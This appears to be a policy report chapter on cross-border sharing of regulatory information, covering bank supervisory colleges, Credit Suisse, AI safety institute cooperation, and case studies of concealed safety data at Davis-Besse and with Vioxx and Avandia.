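The FDA treats manufacturing secrets more strictly than other commercial information. Under the 2015 text of its rules, it generally needed the company's written permission to send them abroad, even when sharing them would have helped public health. One exception let visiting foreign scientists see trade secrets during a joint review. The scientists had to sign a secrecy commitment, have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and read the documents on the FDA's premises, where the agency kept physical control of them. Congress separately loosened the rules for inspections in 2012, and a 2017 agreement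 allowed the FDA to send EU regulators full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

IOSCO's agreement creates no legal obligations, but it is unusually demanding. A regulator may refuse a request if helping would break its own law or harm an essential national interest, but not merely because the suspected conduct is legal in its country. Before a regulator can sign, a team of experts checks that its laws let it do what the agreement requires. In 2013 IOSCO put pressure on members that had stayed out by adopting measures to suspend their votes and bar them from nominating candidates for leadership positions, according to *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* (Flanagan, 2013). An enhanced version of the agreement followed in 2017 and covers auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, from Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC.

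But an investigator has to suspect something before asking for records. Bank supervisors want to hear about trouble before they know what to ask, so they also meet regularly.

### How a supervisory college works

A supervisory college is a standing group of regulators from several countries that oversee the same international firm. The "home" supervisor, usually in the country where the firm has its headquarters, oversees the whole firm, while "host" supervisors oversee the parts in their own countries. The Basel Committee first published principles for bank colleges in 2010, after the financial crisis, and revised them in 2014.

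A bank's home supervisor decides which other supervisors join its college, the group that shares information about the bank. Many large banks have a small "core" college for the supervisors of their most important operations and a wider "universal" college for others. Core members get more detail, such as plans for capital and cash, while the wider group hears mainly about the bank's general risks. The Basel Committee acknowledges that colleges are divided this way because members of a large college tend to share less.

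The arrangement can leave out countries with a lot at stake. For example, a bank might earn 1% of its profits in a small country but hold a third of that country's deposits. Its failure could cause a national crisis there, even though the branch barely matters to the home supervisor. The 2014 principles therefore encourage home supervisors to consider a bank's importance to the host country, but home supervisors still decide which countries to include.

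Core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year. Before a meeting, the home supervisor may ask each host to assess the local business, then combine these assessments into one for the whole group. A host might report that the local subsidiary is lending heavily on shopping centres. If two other hosts report the same, the college has found a risk that may have looked small to each of them. The members can then inspect the bank together and agree on what to tell it. The bank's managers may attend part of the meeting to present their strategy. Between meetings, supervisors keep in touch through calls, secure websites and, in at least one case, a quarterly newsletter.

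Most supervisory colleges do not make decisions, so each supervisor keeps its own powers and responsibilities. EU colleges are an exception, because EU law requires the supervisors of a cross-border group to try to reach joint decisions on how much capital the group needs. Supervisors from outside the EU can contribute, but the decisions do not bind them.

The largest banks also have a crisis management group, where the main home and host authorities plan for "resolution". In a resolution, officials take over a failing bank and impose losses on its investors while its essential services continue. For banks without such a group, the college should write the crisis plan itself.

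### What supervisors think of colleges

Official reviews are fairly positive, but they rely largely on supervisors' opinions of their own work. The Basel Committee surveyed home and host supervisors for its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) and found that sharing had improved since 2015. Supervisors generally considered the amount and relevance of the information appropriate, but home supervisors were more likely than hosts to agree strongly. Hosts were also less satisfied with preparations for a crisis. Since the home supervisor controls most of the information, the hosts' opinion is probably the better guide to how well sharing works.

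Most hosts thought they had useful information about crisis preparedness, but most rated their own contribution to those discussions as limited or non-existent. Hosts who attended every two years or less often were less satisfied than those who attended annually. Some said home supervisors had not made clear what they wanted from hosts.

The Basel Committee found that legal limits, "real or perceived", still held back sharing, and that supervisors could not enforce their memoranda of understanding. Vague requests caused delays, since officials hesitate to release a file without knowing why someone wants it. The committee recommended circulating agendas early, explaining what each host supervisor should contribute, and sharing important news without waiting for the next meeting. These are sensible improvements to routine work, but a survey about meetings cannot show whether a home supervisor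 will be frank with host supervisors when its bank is close to failing.

### What supervisors told each other in 2008

In 2009 the de Larosière Group, which reviewed financial supervision for the European Commission, found that in "too many instances" national supervisors had been unwilling to discuss their banks' weaknesses frankly and early. They shared information especially poorly while the financial crisis was building up, and they came to trust each other less.

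The Icelandic bank Landsbanki collected deposits from roughly 400,000 savers in Britain and the Netherlands through online accounts called Icesave. It operated there through branches, which are legally part of the parent bank, so both countries depended heavily on Iceland's supervision. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not cover the losses. The de Larosière Group concluded that host countries had too little ability to challenge a home supervisor's decisions.

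Home supervisors have reasons to withhold information from host supervisors in a crisis. A leak could start a run on a bank that might otherwise survive. The host supervisor also has a duty to protect its own depositors, so it may order the local branch to keep its cash in the country if it learns that the bank is weak, which can cause the rest of the group to fail. Home supervisors have grounds for this fear, since Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets the day after Iceland took control of the bank.

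Several reforms try to deal with this. One is a legal duty to be frank, but even before 2008 EU law required home supervisors to alert their counterparts to certain emergencies, so a legal duty alone was evidently not enough. The de Larosière Group wanted binding mediation between supervisors, and the EU later gave its new banking authority power to settle some disputes. The group also wanted host supervisors to be able to check whether the home country's deposit insurance was adequate, and to curb a branch's growth early if it wasn't. This last reform seems the most dependable, because it works even when the home supervisor says nothing.

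### Credit Suisse in 2023

Foreign authorities had much more warning before Credit Suisse failed. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, began intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group in the summer of 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). In early October, when customers were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, FINMA also brought in the core college.

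FINMA told the group about the bank's condition, went through two valuations and gave members English translations of its draft legal orders. Foreign officials needed these because the plan would have turned the bank's bonds into shares, and some of the bonds were governed by English law and many were held by Americans. On Saturday, March 18, 2023, members received near-final documents for a resolution. The Swiss authorities had also presented a merger as an alternative, and on Sunday they chose a takeover by UBS.

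A regulator can be open with its foreign counterparts and still reject the plan it prepared with them. The Financial Stability Board found that host authorities had been ready to support the resolution of Credit Suisse. The Swiss authorities feared that imposing losses on bondholders in volatile markets would spread the panic, and chose a takeover by UBS instead. Foreign authorities seem to have accepted the choice. According to an expert report published by the Swiss Federal Department of Finance, they widely welcomed the takeover.

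Communication was weaker outside the inner group. American securities law would have applied to the conversion of the bonds, but the SEC did not receive an invitation to the crisis group until November 2022, and joining took time because its commissioners had to approve the terms. The takeover wiped out about 16 billion francs of a special class of bonds while shareholders received something. Authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the EU then had to reassure investors about similar bonds in their own markets. The Financial Stability Board recommends wider outreach, particularly to countries whose markets open first on a Monday. Its favourable account of the inner group deserves some caution, because the board consists largely of the kinds of authorities it was reviewing and it consulted those involved.

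A home regulator also cannot share what a bank has not told it. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the Swiss regulator FINMA had been asking Credit Suisse since at least 2015 to report major regulatory developments proactively, and the bank did not comply.

Even a published figure could mislead foreign supervisors. In 2017 FINMA granted Credit Suisse's parent company an accounting concession that made its capital look stronger. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that without the concession, the company's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, far less than the rules required. The company disclosed the concession in a form that outsiders could hardly understand. Even a host supervisor that attended many meetings would have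 greatly overestimated the company's capital strength if it relied on the headline ratio.

### What exists for AI

Governments have cooperated on AI mainly by sharing ways of testing models, which is much easier than sharing company secrets. If a British government institute writes a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the test belongs to the institute. It may be too sensitive to publish, but Britain can show it to the United States without asking any AI company. Britain may need the developer's permission to share the results of running that test on an unreleased model, because the institute usually gets access to the model under an agreement with the developer.

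In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed to develop common testing methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff. They also planned to share information about their work where national laws and their contracts, which can include promises to developers, allowed it. In November 2024 institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU launched an international network, which has since run joint testing exercises. In December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

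In late 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly tested two unreleased models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both developers had agreed to the tests, so neither government needed a legal gateway to override a company's wishes. Voluntary access can work well, but a developer can decline the next test.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the banking rules. Article 78 requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets them exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing adequate protection. This provision could cover the reports that developers send the Commission under the EU's code of practice. An American agency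 might have trouble guaranteeing that protection, since US courts still disagree about when an agency may withhold a company's secrets.

California's AI law allows state officials to share reports of serious incidents with the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign regulators as recipients. A foreign government that wanted reports from the many leading developers based in California would probably have to ask the federal government for them or require the companies to report to it directly.

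*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that national authorities give each other "mutual safety assurances" about the developers they oversee, so that they depend less on exchanging files. Britain would accept credible assurances from abroad but keep the power to act directly, in an emergency, against companies whose systems could cause Britain substantial and foreseeable harm.

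An assurance could simply state that the American regulator has examined a model and found its safeguards adequate. It would reveal few secrets, so it should be easier to obtain than the underlying report. But Britain would then rely on the home regulator's judgement, as it did with Icesave. Caputo and colleagues' emergency power would partly address this, though Britain could use it in time only if someone warned it of the danger.

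## Case investigation: the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie, near Toledo, Ohio. In autumn 2001 its operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, gave the NRC false accounts of its past inspections and persuaded the agency to let the reactor run past a safety deadline. After the reactor shut down in February 2002, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through its lid. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

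### How acid ate through the lid

The reactor sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's removable lid, or head, is made of more than 6 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through it and guide the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. The acid can corrode the carbon steel, but the stainless steel lining resists it.

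The nozzles can crack as they age. Water that leaks through a crack usually flashes into steam and leaves the acid behind as a dry powder that does little harm. But under some conditions the acid stays wet, and tests had shown that wet acid could eat about 4 inches of steel a year. The leak can be tiny. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, while the NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources.

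The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) traced most of the damage to one long crack in nozzle 3. The hole beside the nozzle was about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, and went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the lining, at most three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the water. It was not designed to do this, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack.

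If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. If the emergency systems had then failed too, the fuel would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that the estimate was very uncertain.

### What the NRC asked

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. These are more dangerous than lengthwise cracks because they can cause a nozzle to break off and shoot out of the head. On August 3 the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type.

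The NRC asked operators of high-risk plants to describe every inspection of the reactor head in the past four years, including what they found and anything that blocked their view. It recommended that these operators examine all their nozzles by December 31. Any operator that wanted to wait had to explain why waiting would be safe. Operators had to answer under oath within 30 days, and the NRC's accuracy rule required their answers to be complete.

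The staff asked specific questions about the right part of the reactor, but they wanted to know whether a nozzle might break off. One NRC engineer later said that corrosion of the head "was not on the radar screen". From an honest answer, the staff would still have learned that acid deposits covered much of the head.

### What FirstEnergy knew and what it wrote

Engineers could see the top of the reactor head only by pushing a camera through small openings around its edge. In 1996 an engineer, Prasoon Goyal, estimated that he had inspected 50% to 60% of it. He reported that deposits were in the way and suggested cutting access doors, which the plant never installed. After the 1998 inspection, an internal report that Goyal signed described acid over most of the head, with "some large lumps".

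By 2000 the deposits were so thick that they blocked the camera at five of the 18 openings. Workers knocked off chunks with metal bars and sprayed the head with hot water, but left much of the deposit behind. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the cleaning, had put a hold on the head that required action before the reactor could restart. David Geisen, an engineering manager, removed the hold, stating that the crew would clean off all the deposits first. The plant restarted with deposits still on the head. These details come from the appeals court's opinion in Geisen's criminal case, which the NRC (2010) attached to a filing.

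Siemaszko wrote the first draft of the answer to the NRC. He claimed that the 2000 inspection had covered 95% of the nozzles, then changed this to a "majority", then to 90%. Goyal questioned the figures because he knew how much acid had blocked the view. FirstEnergy's September 4 letter mentioned only "some accumulation" of deposits in 2000. Goyal thought the letter exaggerated the inspections, but he eventually signed the internal approval sheet.

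The NRC was not satisfied, and on September 28 it urged the company to consider shutting down before the end of the year. Managers then became more involved in answering the NRC. Geisen told the NRC on October 3 that past inspections had covered the whole head. He later realised that the 1998 and 2000 inspections together had not covered the whole head, so he had Siemaszko add the 1996 inspection to a table showing the condition of each nozzle. The company sent that table on October 17 and repeated it in two letters on October 30.

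For the trial, an expert went through the same inspection videos and counted the nozzles himself:

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy said it had viewed, of 69 | Nozzles the expert could see | Nozzles visible enough to meet the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

An engineer might have counted nozzles he could barely see as "viewed." That might explain the gap for 1998, but it is a poor explanation for 2000, when the company claimed to have viewed almost twice as many nozzles as the expert could find.

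The figure for 1996 mattered most because FirstEnergy's safety calculation needed a nearly complete inspection that year to set its starting date. The company argued that every nozzle had been free of leaks that spring, so no crack could have started before May 1996. By its worst-case estimate, a crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, which meant late 2003. FirstEnergy concluded that the reactor could safely run until April 2002.

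FirstEnergy also falsely wrote that the 1996 video had no narration, so nobody could match the pictures to particular nozzles. Goyal had described the camera's position as it moved. This claim was especially useful to the company because it discouraged the NRC from checking its other false statements.

One of the October 30 letters included photographs that Geisen described in captions as "representative", although they showed none of the larger piles of acid. Another caption stated that someone had verified that one pile was not wet or active, but nobody had. On November 8, Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the videos. Allen Hiser of the NRC later testified that Geisen held the remote control, skipped over bad stretches and did not play the 2000 tape because it was "even worse". Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape.

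If Hiser remembered that remark correctly, it gave the NRC a strong reason to insist on seeing the 2000 tape. Hiser watched the 1996 tape again during the 2002 investigation and saw far more acid than the company had led him to expect.

### Why the NRC dropped its shutdown order

By November the NRC had good reason to think that Davis-Besse's nozzles were cracked, since cracks had been found at all six other reactors from the same manufacturer. On November 21 its staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by December 31. The agency had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once before, at Peach Bottom.

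About a week later, a senior NRC official told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The company offered to shut down on February 16 instead of March 30, run the reactor 7°F cooler, and dedicate an operator to responding to an accident. NRC staff met on November 28 and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The second vote was on whether anyone expected a broken nozzle or other serious event before February 16. Nobody did, and the NRC dropped the order.

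The second vote made the test much easier for FirstEnergy. The bulletin had required the company to show that waiting was safe, but now the staff only had to doubt that an accident would happen within seven weeks.

In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, concluded that the delay was driven "in large part" by a desire to save the company money. He also found that staff had come to demand absolute proof of a danger before closing a plant, although the law let them act if they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. They could not get such proof at Davis-Besse because nobody could inspect the nozzles properly until the reactor shut down.

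The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that most of these findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that safety had come first and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He accepted that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier than they did, a year later. GAO found no records that could settle the argument about money.

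Meserve was right about the cracks, but the risk calculation had other problems. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle breaking and causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor's core at 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 18,500 a year. The NRC put the risk for the seven weeks at roughly 1 in 200,000, though scaling the annual figure gives about 1 in 140,000. Even the NRC's lower estimate was ten times the limit in one of its own guidelines for temporary changes. GAO's consultants also objected that the NRC had ignored corrosion and had not estimated how uncertain its answer was. When the NRC later included the corrosion and other faults at the plant, it put the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000.

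The NRC may not have needed an order to close the plant. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that he had offered to shut it down before December 31 if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would have been enough. The NRC official in charge of reactor regulation confirmed the offer.

### What the NRC could have found itself

The false letters delayed the discovery by a few months at most, whereas the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. During that time the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and GAO lists several signs that were available to them:

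- Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the reactor building. Workers had seldom cleaned these before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Acid clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected particles of rust.
- Unexplained leakage stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999, compared with about 0.06 a few years earlier.
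- A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember it, but told GAO that he would not have thought it important.

The inspectors did not know what these signs meant, so they did not pass all of them on to specialists who might have understood them. The leakage was well under the legal limit, and according to the company's records, workers had cleaned the head. The NRC also rated Davis-Besse a good performer, so it did fewer inspections there, and the regional office was short of staff. Some people at the NRC knew about the tests showing rapid corrosion, but the task force found that this knowledge had not spread widely.

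The NRC told GAO that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information, as any regulator does. But in this case officials already had much of the evidence they needed. Another report from the plant would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood acid corrosion.

### How the false statements came to light

The workers found the hole by accident. Nozzle 3 tipped to one side while they were repairing it, so they looked at the steel around it. The hole was evidence that something had gone badly wrong, but investigators needed the plant's own videos, internal reports and emails to work out who had lied. The approval sheets attached to each letter also listed who had reviewed it.

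In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, its largest ever, and FirstEnergy paid. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle the criminal case against it, as EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports. A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's answers. Goyal and three other employees avoided trial by signing agreements with prosecutors.

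In October 2007 a jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three of the five counts against him. Geisen admitted that the statements were false but said he had relied on colleagues and had not known. The trial judge called it "a close case". The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2010, with one of its three judges partly dissenting. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008, also on three counts.

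The case shows how hard it can be to hold individuals responsible for a report that many people helped to write. Siemaszko drafted it, Goyal objected but then signed it, Cook assembled it, and Geisen approved it. Prosecutors had to prove what each of them knew, but the NRC could use its accuracy rule to penalise the company without that proof.

The financial penalties were also small compared with the cost of the damage. GAO put the cost of the two-year shutdown at about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity. The civil penalty and the criminal settlement together came to about a twentieth of the $640 million.

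### The reforms and their results

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC required plants to examine their reactor heads more thoroughly, trained its inspectors to recognise acid corrosion and changed how they follow up on unresolved problems. Before Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, FirstEnergy had to replace the head and the plant's management. It also had to commission an independent review of the plant's attitude to safety every year for five years.

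GAO judged that severe corrosion of a reactor head was now unlikely "any time soon", but less than half of the planned changes were complete by then. The NRC rejected two of GAO's recommendations because it thought that it already had enough guidance on when to close a plant, and that looking for early signs of declining safety would draw it into managing plants. GAO disagreed on both points. NRC staff had borrowed guidance for Davis-Besse that was meant for licence changes and did not explain how to use the safety factors it listed. The NRC could analyse data for changes in a company's performance without telling it how to run its plant. GAO also found that the NRC had no adequate system for checking whether its past remedies had worked, although problems such as poor communication had already shown up in earlier incidents.

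During a scheduled shutdown in 2010, the new examinations found cracks in about two dozen nozzles on Davis-Besse's replacement head, and the company repaired them before they caused serious corrosion. This is encouraging evidence for regular physical examination, but much weaker evidence that operators have become more candid, because the examinations would have found the cracks either way.

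## Case investigations: heart risks of Vioxx and Avandia

Vioxx was a painkiller made by Merck, and Avandia was a diabetes pill made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The FDA approved both in May 1999, and within a few years there was evidence that each might cause heart attacks. Merck and GSK gave the FDA a good deal of accurate data, whereas the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant gave its regulator false statements. But some of the drug companies' data arrived late, some was left out of the reports where it belonged, and Merck presented some in a way that made the danger look smaller. Lawsuits and a Senate inquiry later opened the companies' files, so outsiders can compare what each company knew with what it told the FDA and what doctors heard.

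### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach, and Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to avoid this. Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day and the rest took naproxen, typically for nine months. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

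Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protects the heart as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that VIGOR could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The excess heart attacks were also few and non-fatal, according to *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. Still, to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

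The New England Journal of Medicine published the VIGOR trial in November 2000. The article's figures included 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The other three happened after the date on which Merck had stopped counting heart problems, although it went on counting stomach problems for another month. The article stated that the difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and the comparison drug was significant only among patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. The three patients left out were not in that group. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" after learning that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication. The authors replied that they had followed a cut-off date chosen in advance.

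The FDA knew more than the journal's readers did. Merck told the agency about the three extra heart attacks in October 2000, and the agency posted the fuller data online the following February for a meeting of its advisers. That month it also prepared two reports on possible heart problems, but it required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The new label did not appear until April 2002, two years after Merck had the first results. In the meantime, the FDA warned Merck to stop playing down the heart attacks in its marketing.

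Outside researchers used what the FDA had posted. In 2001 the cardiologists Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol published a review that questioned the safety of Vioxx and similar drugs. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis of unpublished VIGOR figures from FDA reports, which found significantly more serious clotting problems, such as heart attacks and strokes, among patients on Vioxx.

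The published report of another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted the deaths of some participants, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. The lead author said that Merck had run the trial and written the first draft, and that he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. One trial, protocol 091, enrolled 692 people who probably or possibly had the disease. Another, protocol 078, enrolled 1,457 older people with mild cognitive impairment. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from lawsuits to compare three accounts of how many participants in these trials died.

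| Who saw the figures | Protocol 091: deaths on Vioxx / placebo | Protocol 078: deaths on Vioxx / placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck staff, April 2001 | 13 / 3 | 21 / 9 |
| The FDA, July 2001 | 14 / 8 | 15 / 9 |
| Journal readers, 2004 and 2005 | 9 / 2 | 24 / 15, plus 17 / 5 after patients stopped treatment |

The April figures come from a memo by a Merck statistician, who used an intention-to-treat analysis. This counts deaths among everyone assigned to a group, including people who have stopped taking their pills. Merck had planned to use this method to assess safety in these trials. After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician found that patients assigned to Vioxx had died at three times the rate of those assigned to placebo. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1.6 to 5.8 times, so the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

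Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a safety report that counted the deaths differently and found no specific increase in risk. For protocol 091, Merck added the three months after the trial ended, which brought in five more deaths on placebo and only one more on Vioxx. For protocol 078, it apparently left out anyone who had died more than 14 days after stopping treatment. That trial's Vioxx count was therefore six lower than in April, while its placebo count was the same.

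Counting only deaths during treatment can be reasonable. If a drug is dangerous only while people take it, counting later deaths makes the danger harder to see. Psaty and Kronmal accept this but point out that harm may continue after people stop taking a drug, and that side effects may cause them to stop. The argument also does not account for Merck's use of a different rule for each trial.

Even with these figures, the FDA noticed that too many people had died in protocol 091. On December 5, 2001, it asked Merck whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing the research knew, and whether they thought it ethical to continue protocol 078. Merck replied that protocol 078 had no safety board and that it had not told the ethics committees because it saw no safety issue. It called the differences small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet in slides for an internal meeting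 a month earlier, Merck had combined these trials with a third and found that patients on Vioxx were more than twice as likely to die, whether it counted all deaths or only those during treatment.

Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis. By then protocol 078 had run for about two more years, during which 20 people assigned to Vioxx and 12 assigned to placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped the trial early. Patients on Vioxx were also more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's, which the drug was supposed to prevent.

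The journal articles gave doctors the death counts without tests of statistical significance, and described Vioxx as well tolerated. The article on protocol 091 also called all 11 deaths it reported "non-drug related".

Merck said Psaty and Kronmal's criticisms were "false, misleading or lack context" and that it had provided complete mortality data, according to American Medical News (2008). Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for people suing the company, which is a reason for caution about their interpretation. But the April memo and the letter to the FDA are Merck's own documents.

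### The withdrawal of Vioxx

The APPROVe trial, which tested whether 25 mg of Vioxx a day could prevent growths in the bowel, finally compared the drug's long-term heart risks with those of a placebo. Of nearly 2,600 participants, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another clotting problem. This trial did have an outside safety board, which recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004.

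Estimates of the harm differ widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* attributes about 100,000 American heart attacks and 10,000 deaths to Vioxx. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, with 40,000 to 60,000 deaths.

In November 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million to settle the US government's case. About $322 million was a criminal fine for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The criminal charge did not concern Merck's reports to the FDA. The rest of the money settled civil claims, including allegations that Merck had misled doctors about heart safety. Merck did not admit liability for the civil claims.

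### What GSK knew about Avandia

John Buse, a diabetes specialist, warned in 1999 that Avandia (rosiglitazone) might harm the heart. GSK executives called him a "renegade" and complained to his university, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). The executive who phoned the university denied that he meant to intimidate Buse.

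In 2005 GSK pooled its trials, which covered 11,586 patients. Those taking Avandia had a 29% higher risk of myocardial ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart that can cause chest pain or a heart attack. A larger analysis in 2006, of 14,237 patients, found a 31% increase. The Senate report calls this work "observational", which understates its strength, because the pooled trials were randomised.

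GSK told the FDA about the 2005 result that October and submitted the updated analysis in August 2006. It also sent a study of patient records by the research company Ingenix, which had found no significant problem. The FDA later told Congress that it had not discussed the data publicly because the two studies were inconsistent and it had begun its own re-analysis. The re-analysis was still unfinished nine months later. GSK posted its pooled analysis on its website, but most doctors who prescribed Avandia probably never saw it.

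### How two outsiders found the same risk

Steven Nissen, who had helped raise the alarm about Vioxx, asked GSK for the data on individual patients in its Avandia trials. GSK would provide them only if one of its own statisticians did the analysis, and Nissen refused.

In late April 2007, he and his colleague Kathy Wolski found another source, a website where GSK posted its trial results. GSK had agreed to post them in 2004 to settle a lawsuit in New York, as Medical Xpress (2010) explains. He and Wolski submitted an article within days of finding the website. It supplied 35 of their 42 trials, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal.

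Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia (odds ratio 1.43). The 95% confidence interval was 1.03 to 1.98, so the true increase could plausibly have been anything from 3% to 98%. They also found more deaths from heart disease and related causes, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

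The raw totals do not show this increase. Heart attacks occurred in 86 of 15,560 patients on Avandia and 72 of 12,283 others, a slightly lower rate on Avandia. But adding up the patients is misleading because the trials differed in length and in how they divided people between treatments. A long trial called ADOPT contributed many of the heart attacks and had twice as many patients in its comparison groups as on Avandia. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients within each trial before combining the results.

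They acknowledged that most of the trials were not designed to study heart attacks, and that classifying a few cases differently could have changed the result. Without individual patients' records, they could not tell when a heart attack happened or whether the same patient later died. They pointed out that GSK held all of this information, and that the FDA had study reports the public could not see.

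The article appeared on May 21, 2007, and the FDA issued a safety alert the same day. That November, the FDA added its strongest type of warning, about heart attacks, to Avandia's label. Outsiders with poorer data had made public a risk that the company had already reported and the FDA was still considering.

### GSK's response in private and in public

GSK had read the article almost three weeks before publication. A scientist reviewing it for the journal, who was also a GSK consultant, had faxed the company his confidential copy. GSK's statistician checked the calculations and saw "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". The head of research, Moncef Slaoui, told colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all found comparable increases in heart risk, between 30% and 43%. In public, GSK said it strongly disagreed with Nissen's conclusions.

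GSK replied to Nissen's analysis with a large trial called RECORD, which was weak evidence on whether Avandia caused heart attacks. One large trial is usually better evidence than many small ones, so GSK could accept Nissen's arithmetic and still doubt that the drug caused them. But according to the Senate report, GSK had known since at least 2004 that too few patients in RECORD were having heart problems for it to be conclusive. The company had expected 11% of patients a year to have one of the problems it was counting, but only about 3.5% did. It still told readers of The Lancet that RECORD was "compelling evidence" of safety. Slaoui was more careful before Congress, calling the interim results reassuring but not fully conclusive.

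GSK accused the Senate staff of quoting selectively and rejected "any allegations of concealing safety information". It also said it had volunteered heart data to the FDA in 2005 and kept the agency up to date, according to the AP's *GSK Criticizes Senate's Avandia Report* (2010). The timing of its submissions supports much of this defence. The Senate report's criticism of how GSK treated its critics and what it told doctors is more convincing than any suggestion that the FDA knew nothing.

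### The missing studies and the guilty plea

FDA inspectors who visited GSK between August and November 2007 found that, since 2001, it had left Avandia studies out of the reports that companies must regularly send the FDA once a drug is on sale. Richwine reports in *U.S. FDA says Glaxo failed to report Avandia data* that GSK had not disclosed nine of the studies at all until September 2007. Another 11 were missing from the annual reports, although the FDA had received the information in other ways.

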